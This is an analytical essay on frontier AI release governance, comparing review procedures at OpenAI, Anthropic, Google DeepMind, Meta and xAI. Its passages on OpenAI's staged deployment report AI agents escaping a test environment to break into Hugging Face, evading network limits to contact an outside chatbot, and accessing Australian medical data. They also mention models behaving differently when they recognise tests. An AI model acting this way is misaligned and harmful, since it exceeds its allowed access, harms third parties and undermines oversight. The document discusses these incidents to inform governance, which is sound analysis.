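# Speed and breadth of review in frontier AI release decisions

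## How a frontier model reaches release and who decides

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before one of these companies offers a new model to the public, someone there has to judge whether it is safe enough. The release decision is the choice to make the model available outside the company, release it with limits, or withhold it. California and the European Union now regulate parts of the process, but the companies still make the decision and write most of the rules for making it.

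Opinions differ on how many people should take part in a release decision. Some favour a small team with the authority to act fast. Others want more reviewers to examine the evidence first. One can also argue for leaving the decision to one accountable person while protecting staff who object.

Under any of these arrangements, a company can make two kinds of error. A false go is releasing a model it should have held, and a false hold is holding back a model that was safe to release. Being more cautious alone reduces false goes but increases false holds; only better evidence reduces both. OpenAI has sometimes leaned towards caution. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European legal requirements, the company reports treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

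### From training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the text.

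OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to behave as its developers intend, which is called alignment, and restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Automatic filters check users' requests and the model's actions and block those classified as dangerous, while a monitoring system looks for odd behaviour so that staff can step in. How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes as the model moves toward release.

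During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The model has not finished its safety training, and much of what it does in training happens without a person looking at each step. Researchers may also run it in larger configurations than the public ever gets (OpenAI's example is a group of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics). The company therefore trains frontier models with no internet connection. It also tests the barriers with a red team, which is a group of people or models assigned to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses before others do. Here, several of OpenAI's strongest models work together to try to reach the internet or break out. A central system called the Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

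OpenAI added these precautions recently, after two incidents. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plan to release carried out most of the attack. Then on September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job took two and a half hours to stop. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Neither incident followed a release decision. Because a model can do harm outside a company before it is released, review needs to start earlier than just before launch.

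OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases, but OpenAI doubts that the argument for an AI model could soon be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", so the term describes a goal at OpenAI more than a document one can expect to find for each model.

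Next, staff start using the model for ordinary work, for instance in the employees' version of ChatGPT. It can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model can directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as slipping past a security restriction. In others, staff replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave.

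OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several more ways the company tests alignment: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and staff use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits meant to stress the model's alignment. A model that recognises a fixed test may behave differently than it would in real work. Staff use partly makes up for this, because people give the model real tasks. The company monitors everything the model does during this use and considers what it observes when deciding on release.

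Public release brings many more users, some of whom want to use the model to cause harm. Before release, OpenAI therefore runs a larger set of safety tests, attacks the model again with an automated in-house system, and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer form of outside scrutiny that OpenAI has been trying since November 2026. Four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, and have a secure place to work on its premises. At release, OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Most outsiders see detailed evidence for the first time in the system card, after the release decision has been made.

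The company can release the model in stages, admitting a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in. It can also reserve the strongest capabilities for people it has vetted, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity defenders, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for users who are trying to mount cyberattacks, make biological weapons or copy the model, and for cases where the model itself has misbehaved.

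### Speed, breadth and authority

Review before release can vary in at least three ways, though debates about release often treat "more review" as a single quantity. Speed is the time between a model being ready for testing and the release decision. Breadth is how many people with different knowledge and interests examine the evidence before the decision. Authority is whether a reviewer can stop a release or can only advise.

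The companies' own rules show that a broad review can be quick and that a slow one may have no power to stop a release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company shares its full periodic risk assessment with at least 200 employees. Since they can all read it at the same time, this need not take longer than a review by five people, but reading it doesn't give any of them the power to block anything. In some circumstances, Anthropic also engages outside reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days. Their work takes longer and they may publish sharp criticism, but they can't stop a release either.

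The number of reviewers is a poor measure of a review's breadth. Twenty engineers from the team that built a model have much the same knowledge and the same interest in seeing it released, so a biologist with no stake in the launch may add more than the twentieth engineer. The speed of a review depends heavily on which tests it includes. OpenAI now releases models so often that it relies on automated evaluations and keeps slower work, such as laboratory studies, for cases that seem to need it. A company can therefore shorten a review without removing any reviewers. It can also take away the reviewers' power to reject a release without changing the schedule.

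### OpenAI: an advisory group and a chief executive who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) contains the company's rules for release decisions. It covers risks of severe harm, meaning harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk. In biology, for example, it would give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during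 development.

The review starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group that reviews risk evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership on release. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts or tests by an independent laboratory. For a model over a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each path to harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. It tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which in effect means watching for unnecessary holds on release.

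Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair settles the group's final view if it needs one. The group then sends its recommendation and reasons to leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a vote by prolonging debate. A board committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

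The CEO appoints the SAG's members and can go ahead without them. However, OpenAI documents its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, so they can find a record if the CEO overrules the group. The SAG's own authority is mostly over matters before and after the release decision. It approves the threat models behind the tests, which describe how severe harm could happen, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. According to 日本時事新聞, it also now has the final say when staff disagree about whether to make a safety incident public.

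OpenAI's board has more formal power. Its Safety and Security Committee had four members in late 2025 and was chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Sam Altman, the CEO, had left the committee in 2024. Kolter told reporters that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until certain mitigations were in place (Fortune, 2025). But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's October 2025 conversion into a more conventional company, interprets the conversion agreements as letting the committee halt a release outright. OpenAI has not published the contract language that would show what the committee may approve or forbid.

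Testifying in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, Kolter recalled two occasions when the committee formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many others, he said, it asked for information or more data, and the request itself delayed the model. He also testified that nobody at the company had pushed back. Apparently a reviewer can slow a release by asking questions, without using a veto. The reasons for the two formal delays are unknown, so it is unclear whether they prevented false gos or were false holds. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly, because its members are part-time directors, there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff, and all of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

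On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which the company had never before given a model. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

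The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contained no such standard. OpenAI had paused some training in August and held back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on August 28, and on September 1 it described the safeguards it would require for Astra in a post outside the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising when it already needed a standard, and pointed out in September that the framework had not changed since April 2025. OpenAI did slow down and specify safeguards, but it wrote the standard when it already had a particular model to apply it to, which is what writing rules in advance is supposed to avoid.

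The stage reviews of November 2026 add checkpoints before release but do not seem to change who makes the final decision. According to 日本時事新聞, the SAG may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Advisers can influence a model's development more easily when it first leaves containment than in the week before launch. Appendix B's division of roles, in which the SAG advises and the CEO decides, fits the new stages as well as it fitted the old process.

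A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has legal force. Published in May 2026, it is the company's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which penalizes companies that break their own frameworks. It sets a lower bar for harm, counting a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company must also write down why it finds the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification, whereas in the Preparedness Framework the SAG itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Not For Private Gain therefore calls the newer document a watered-down version. OpenAI presents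 the two as complementary and intends to keep using both, but it faces less legal risk if it departs from the Preparedness Framework, which describes the stronger role for the SAG.

### Anthropic: two approvers, a board and a trust

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. It centres on the Risk Report, a broad assessment of the dangers of all the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each launch. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misbehaviour or automated research than those it has already covered.

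Specialists at Anthropic draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and this feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, reviews major contracts and receives reports of possible breaches. Unlike the chair of OpenAI's SAG, this officer shares in the decision. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the CEO, so it is unclear from the text whether the officer has a real veto.

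After approving a Risk Report, the CEO and the officer promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body of trustees that Anthropic set up to represent its public mission in how the company is run. Ordinarily, neither body has to approve the report or the decisions. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that the company adds little to the risk that rival models already pose, both must explicitly approve the report. The board also approves changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the trust.

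Outside review is required only when a report meets two conditions. First, it must cover a "highly capable" model. Anthropic's models qualify if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, probably in part because of automated research. Second, the public version must leave out so much that a reasonable outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions. The CEO, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare that a report meets this second condition, which is included because outsiders can check a nearly complete report themselves and need a reviewer with privileged access only when they cannot. The trust can also request an outside review at any time.

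Neither the reviewers nor the organisations they work for may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers must also have no close personal ties to anyone at the company, and the trust must approve the choice. The weak point is that they receive the report after the CEO and the officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism comes too late to inform that approval, though it can embarrass the company and influence its next decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the full outside review finished before the board and the trust see the report, and may make this a requirement. About once a year, it also hires a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

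### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have published similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists accountability, through both internal and external oversight, as a common element of these policies. The policies differ a good deal in who has the power to decide.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised, a model that reaches an early-warning threshold triggers a response plan, which a corporate governance body must review and approve. Google named three candidates for this role without specifying which would act in a given case: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both inside Google DeepMind, and Google's own Trust and Compliance Council. If a model reaches a capability level at which misuse becomes a serious danger,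 the company may make it generally available only after the appropriate body has found the safety case adequate. On paper, this gives the councils more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has, because a council can hold up a release by withholding approval.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision with a leadership team. Staff from several disciplines assess the risk, and the team then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release. xAI's framework of August 2025 instead assigned individual "risk owners" to areas such as weapons or loss of control. It is clear from this whom to ask about a given danger, but much less clear who weighs the dangers together on the day of a release.

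### The rules side by side

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can also ask for delays |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and colleagues; outside reviewers in some cases | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if the case depends on rivals' risks | No specific rule; the board and the trust receive the decision |
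| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance council, for models past a danger threshold | Not specified |
| Meta (February 2025) | Staff who assess the risk | A leadership team | Not specified |

The last column covers only what the companies have written into their safety policies. A board normally has power over its chief executive even if the policy doesn't mention it. But a director who wants to use that general power to stop a launch has to initiate the challenge, whereas OpenAI already has a written rule that provides for stopping a launch.

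The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies in six areas for its AI Safety Index, including governance and accountability. In the July 2025 edition, its expert panel gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. These overall grades also cover areas such as risk assessment and information sharing, so they are only a rough guide to which companies have better release processes. They predate OpenAI's restructuring and the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

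## The case for small teams with the authority to decide

Most of these companies already leave the final decision to a few people. Supporters of small teams also want fewer people involved in the review, so that the staff who know a model best can release it without first persuading reviewers elsewhere in the company. They argue that each extra reviewer will slow the decision but may not improve it.

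Meta acted on this view in October 2025, when it cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in its AI division after concluding that its older AI groups had become too bureaucratic. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", in a memo quoted in Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Half of xAI's founders had left by early 2026, and Elon Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The newsletter Engineering Leadership reports that the most successful projects of the team behind OpenAI's Codex usually come from groups of two or three people.

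These statements are mostly about building products. None of them proposes letting three engineers alone judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Five arguments extend the case to release decisions, some more convincingly than others.

### Coordination costs

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave the classic account of why coordination gets harder as teams grow in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Adding people speeds up cotton picking because the pickers don't need to talk to each other, but programmers do. Each newcomer also needs training, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. If each part of the work must be coordinated separately with every other part, the communication effort grows much faster, because a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs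 and twenty form 190, so a group four times as large has 19 times as many pairs to coordinate.

If reviewers have to agree, and each must settle differences with all the others, the time they need grows roughly with the square of their number. Each additional reviewer probably finds less, because earlier reviewers have already caught the obvious faults. So beyond some fairly small team size, what another reviewer would find doesn't justify the added delay.

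Brooks also worked through an example of adding people to a late project. Three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the work planned for the first month takes two. If the estimate was wrong only for that part, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people to finish on time. One of the original three then spends a month training them. After that month, the five people have one month to do more than seven person-months of work, and the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. A company that calls in new reviewers just before a launch runs the same risk, because the staff who must brief them are probably still working on the model.

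Brooks's formula is a good objection to a committee that must agree on everything, but it is a weak argument against wide consultation because it applies only when everyone has to coordinate with everyone else. If nineteen reviewers send written comments to a twentieth person who decides, there are 19 lines of communication instead of 190. Anthropic's practice of sharing its risk assessment widely among its staff is closer to cotton picking, which people can do without coordinating with each other, than to programming.

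Brooks also offers little support to anyone who wants to release quickly, because his advice would produce a small team and a long period of testing. He thought a project could manage with fewer people if it took more months, and that the only risk was an obsolete product. He set aside half of the schedule for testing and called it "peculiarly disastrous" to leave too little time for the final system test, because nobody notices the delay until the product is almost due.

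OpenAI recently described three engineers who built an internal software product by directing Codex and merged about 1,500 code changes in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day. To the company's surprise, throughput rose as the team grew to seven, even though the number of pairs of engineers rose from three to 21. AI agents may reduce the need for engineers to coordinate, but seven is still a small team, and a count of code changes is weak evidence of anyone's judgement.

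A large company can launch quickly too. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, recalled that Codex went from its first line of code to public launch in seven weeks, Gizmodo reported. He worked at OpenAI for just over a year, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, according to Willison (2025). The seven weeks include building the product, so they don't show how long its review took. Kathleen Eisenhardt's study of computer companies, discussed in a later section, found that fast decision-makers used more information than slow ones, so deciding fast doesn't have to mean consulting less.

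### One accountable owner

People tend to be more careful with a decision when they must answer for it personally. On a committee, each member can assume that someone else checked the difficult part, and can blame the others afterwards. A company that names one owner should therefore get a more careful decision, and it will know whom to ask if the decision turns out badly. OpenAI's Codex team encourages this kind of ownership. Engineering Leadership reports that one engineer sometimes plans and builds an entire feature, handles its launch and then improves it based on user feedback.

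Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, worried that procedure can become an excuse. In his shareholder letter for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he described junior leaders who defend a bad outcome by saying that they followed the process. A dozen people who sign off on a safety review could offer the same defence if each completed their step but none judged whether the model was safe.

Musk has gone further and rejected the idea of a separate safety department. Replying in February 2026 to former employees' complaints about xAI, he wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had posted the complaints, quotes the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and disputes it, noting that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance.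 He agrees that everyone should share responsibility for safety but thinks a company still needs people dedicated to it. Musk's position is also hard to reconcile with the argument for a single owner, because making safety everyone's job leaves no particular person accountable for it. Committees usually draw the same complaint.

The former employees had told The Verge, a technology news site, that little safety review remained at xAI. One called safety "a dead org". Another said that engineers immediately put their work into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed it. The Verge named neither of them, and former staff may have grievances, but Musk did not say in his reply whether anyone was reviewing the models.

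Even a clearly named owner may gain from launching. Meta's changes to its risk reviews illustrate this, though they concern features of Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook more than frontier models. Under the old system, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, and the team would decide whether a project needed it.

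Meta's chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, called this "empowering product teams". But Meta judges those teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

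An owner in this position will feel a false hold very differently from a false go, because colleagues notice a missed launch at once, while the harm from a false go may come months later, affect strangers and be hard to trace to the model. No penalty for one employee could be proportionate to thousands of deaths, the scale of harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. Naming an owner still helps, but only if the company holds that person responsible for both kinds of error and someone with no stake in the launch checks the evidence.

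### Knowledge close to the model

The staff who train and test a model see its failures first-hand. They know which results were borderline and which tests never worked properly. Much of this detail is lost as the evidence moves up through a company, because each person who summarises it leaves out what seems minor. If a good release decision depends on such details, the people who know them are better placed to make it than a committee reading a summary.

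Musk also worries about this loss of detail. In technical reviews he prefers to hear from the people who work under his direct subordinates, and he doesn't let them prepare. Otherwise, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he would get "glazed", or flattered. Mowshowitz likes the practice but thinks it would be hard to keep the incentives right. Musk hears the details directly this way and still makes the decision at the top. A company that fears losing detail can likewise have its decision-makers question the testers directly.

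Musk makes a related point about governments. In a July 2026 interview, he said it is "quite difficult" for an official who lacks deep technical understanding and "isn't driving the frontier of AI" to know whether a model should be released. Yet in the same interview, reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he proposed giving rival companies a week or two to examine each new model before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". These reviewers would have the expertise he finds lacking in government, without having built the model, though they might exaggerate its dangers to hold back a competitor. Even so, a reviewer can understand frontier models very well without belonging to the team that built the one under review, a distinction that Musk's proposal makes and the argument from closeness misses.

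Belonging to that team may distort a person's judgement. Brooks thought that all programmers were optimists who expected fewer bugs than they would find. He wrote that people who make things blame their materials for difficulties that often come from their own ideas, because "our pride colors our judgment". Bezos wanted the owner of a product to "love the offering", and then to use testing and research to find the blind spots. Neither man measured the effect, so these are only the impressions of experienced managers. But advocates of small teams admire both men, and both thought that makers needed a check on their enthusiasm. At an AI company the problem could be worse if the same team chooses the safety tests, because the tests may also miss a danger that the team failed to imagine during training.

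### One-way and two-way doors

In his letter for 2015, Bezos divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions, which he called one-way doors, are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He wanted companies to make these slowly, with deliberation and consultation. Type 2 decisions, or two-way doors, can be reversed, and he wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to make them quickly. He thought large companies too often applied one slow process to every decision. His successor, Andy Jassy, described the distinction as a long-held philosophy in a more recent letter to Amazon's shareholders.

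The argument for small teams is that most decisions can be reversed (they are "two-way doors"), and that when a company can easily undo a mistake, it loses more by waiting than by sometimes being wrong. In Amazon's letter for 2016, Bezos suggests deciding with about 70% of the information you wish you had, because waiting for 90% usually means being slow. He adds that a company must be good at recognising and correcting its bad decisions for this to work.

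The same letter recommends the phrase "disagree and commit", which seems to go back to Andy Grove of Intel, according to Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos says a 3-word phrase can help you make decisions quickly*. People who disagree state their objection, then fully support the decision once it is made. Bezos' example is a show that Amazon's film and television studio wanted to make. He told the team he doubted that it would be interesting enough and thought the business terms weren't very good. The team still wanted to go ahead, and he agreed at once, which was much faster than making them convince him. When teams have fundamentally different aims, he advised them to take the dispute quickly to senior managers, since otherwise "whoever has more stamina carries the decision". OpenAI's rule that its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" also guards against decisions being settled by stamina.

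"Disagree and commit" suits disagreements that more evidence cannot resolve. A television show is a convenient example, because nobody could know beforehand whether people would watch it and a flop would cost Amazon only money. An objection to releasing an AI model is often different. If a tester suspects that the safeguards fail in some situation, another week of testing might settle the matter, and asking the tester to commit would give up that chance.

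Whether a release is a two-way door depends on how the company makes the model available. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, although that doesn't undo harm already done. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can copy them and the developer can't take them back. By Bezos' own standard, small teams could decide many releases, but the most dangerous ones, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, call for slow deliberation instead.

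Someone also has to decide whether a release is reversible. If the team that wants to launch decides this, it can qualify for the quick process by calling its own release reversible. Meta's product teams had much the same power when they could choose whether a project needed human review. A company could avoid this by having someone else judge which releases are reversible and letting the small team decide on those.

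### Learning from real use

OpenAI's case for releasing models early rests on what people learn by using them. In 2019, the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. At the time, it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, to arrive in one sudden leap, so it made sense to treat weaker systems with outsized caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI says it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It therefore favours iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and using the experience to make the next one safer.

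The argument assumes that some faults appear only in real use, that today's models are weak enough for people to survive and correct those faults, and that each model resembles the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over. If all three are true, a long review before release delays the evidence that would make later models safer, and, as OpenAI puts it, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

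Good evidence supports the first premise. OpenAI reported that it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of incidents with the model. Staff turned the observed failures into new tests, and improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in production. But because the faults appeared during internal use, the case supports trying a model on real work before release at least as well as it supports early release.

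The other two premises are weaker. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the post a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, argues against learning as one goes. If there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, it says, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result. This objection is decisive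 for a model that could plausibly cause extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the error, but it has little force against a model that could not. A company therefore has to know which kind of model it has before it can rely on iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the post's burden of proof favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a standard, weak testing would make release easier because it would produce less evidence of danger.

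The case for iterative deployment also supports small teams less than their advocates might hope. A wide group of reviewers could choose a staged release to gather evidence from use as readily as a small team could. After the release, someone has to look for faults and be willing to restrict the model, and the people who have just launched it may be reluctant to do so.

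## The case for broad review before release

Supporters of broad review think the people who build a model are reluctant to look for its faults even before launch, when the company can still hold it back. They want people with different knowledge and interests to examine the evidence first. Some also want a body outside the company to make the final decision.

### Knowledge that no single team has

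A frontier model can cause harm in largely unrelated fields. It takes a biologist with laboratory experience to judge whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen, and a penetration tester to judge whether it could break into a hospital's network. A psychiatrist may recognise that the model is feeding a user's delusion in a conversation that an engineer would call friendly. A lawyer may know that a planned feature is illegal in a country where the company has many customers.

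OpenAI has separate research leaders for the severe risks posed by cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, according to a company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework tracks the same three areas, which do not include mental health. Yet in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), endorsed a California bill that would require safeguards to protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots from harmful content. A review confined to the three areas could miss harms that the company wants the law to address.

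Reviewers with different knowledge are also likely to miss different things. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or one in eight. If they share the same training and blind spots, it may stay close to one in two. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., Apollo Research, 2025) compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

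The same arithmetic counts against broad review if every reviewer can block a release. If each of the three would wrongly object to one safe model in ten, the company would hold back 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of its safe models. It can avoid many of these false holds by letting many people examine the evidence and having a single body weigh their objections, so that a mistaken objection blocks a release only if that body accepts it.

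### Interests inside and outside the room

The people who build a model often also test it during training. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they have strong incentives to develop and deploy the model quickly, so they might downplay or ignore worrying results, "consciously or not". Even an honest engineer may rerun a test and look for a bug when the result is worrying, but take less care when it is reassuring.

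Safety frameworks can add to the pressure. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. Schuett expects the people involved to lean towards finding the safeguards adequate, because a pause would be extremely costly. A stricter rule gives a company more to gain by deciding that the rule doesn't apply, which increases the need for reviewers who don't benefit from that decision.

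Many of the people a release could harm have no part in the decision. Hugging Face had no say in the test from which OpenAI's models escaped. Jackson (2026) reports in the Transformer article *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, in another incident, OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Someone with a duty to protect the patients could have attended a safety review on their behalf.

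The people who would benefit from a release are usually absent from the review too. Lehane cites a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help people strengthen critical systems before attackers widely have similar tools. A hospital that could have used a new model to fix its software loses that chance if the company holds the model back. A panel made up only of people who fear harm would therefore have its own bias, towards holding back models that should be released.

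### Writing for a sceptical reader

A team that must justify a release to outsiders can't rely on its members' shared assumptions. If it writes that a filter blocks dangerous questions, an outsider will want to know which questions the testers tried, in which languages, and what happened when they rephrased them. While preparing its answers, the team may discover that nobody checked, and it can then run the missing tests before the review begins.

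A clear record also helps a company's own staff. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Staff who don't know what their company promised can't notice or object when it breaks a promise.

A team writing to win approval will choose the evidence that best supports its case, and a well-written case can persuade people of something false. Reviewers therefore need access to the model as well as the written case. Stix and colleagues want expert testers to have adequate time, to see the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and to be able to train the model further, which can bring out hidden abilities.

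### Internal audit

Schuett proposes that AI developers adopt the internal audit function from other industries. This is a team inside the company that evaluates how well the company manages its risks. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

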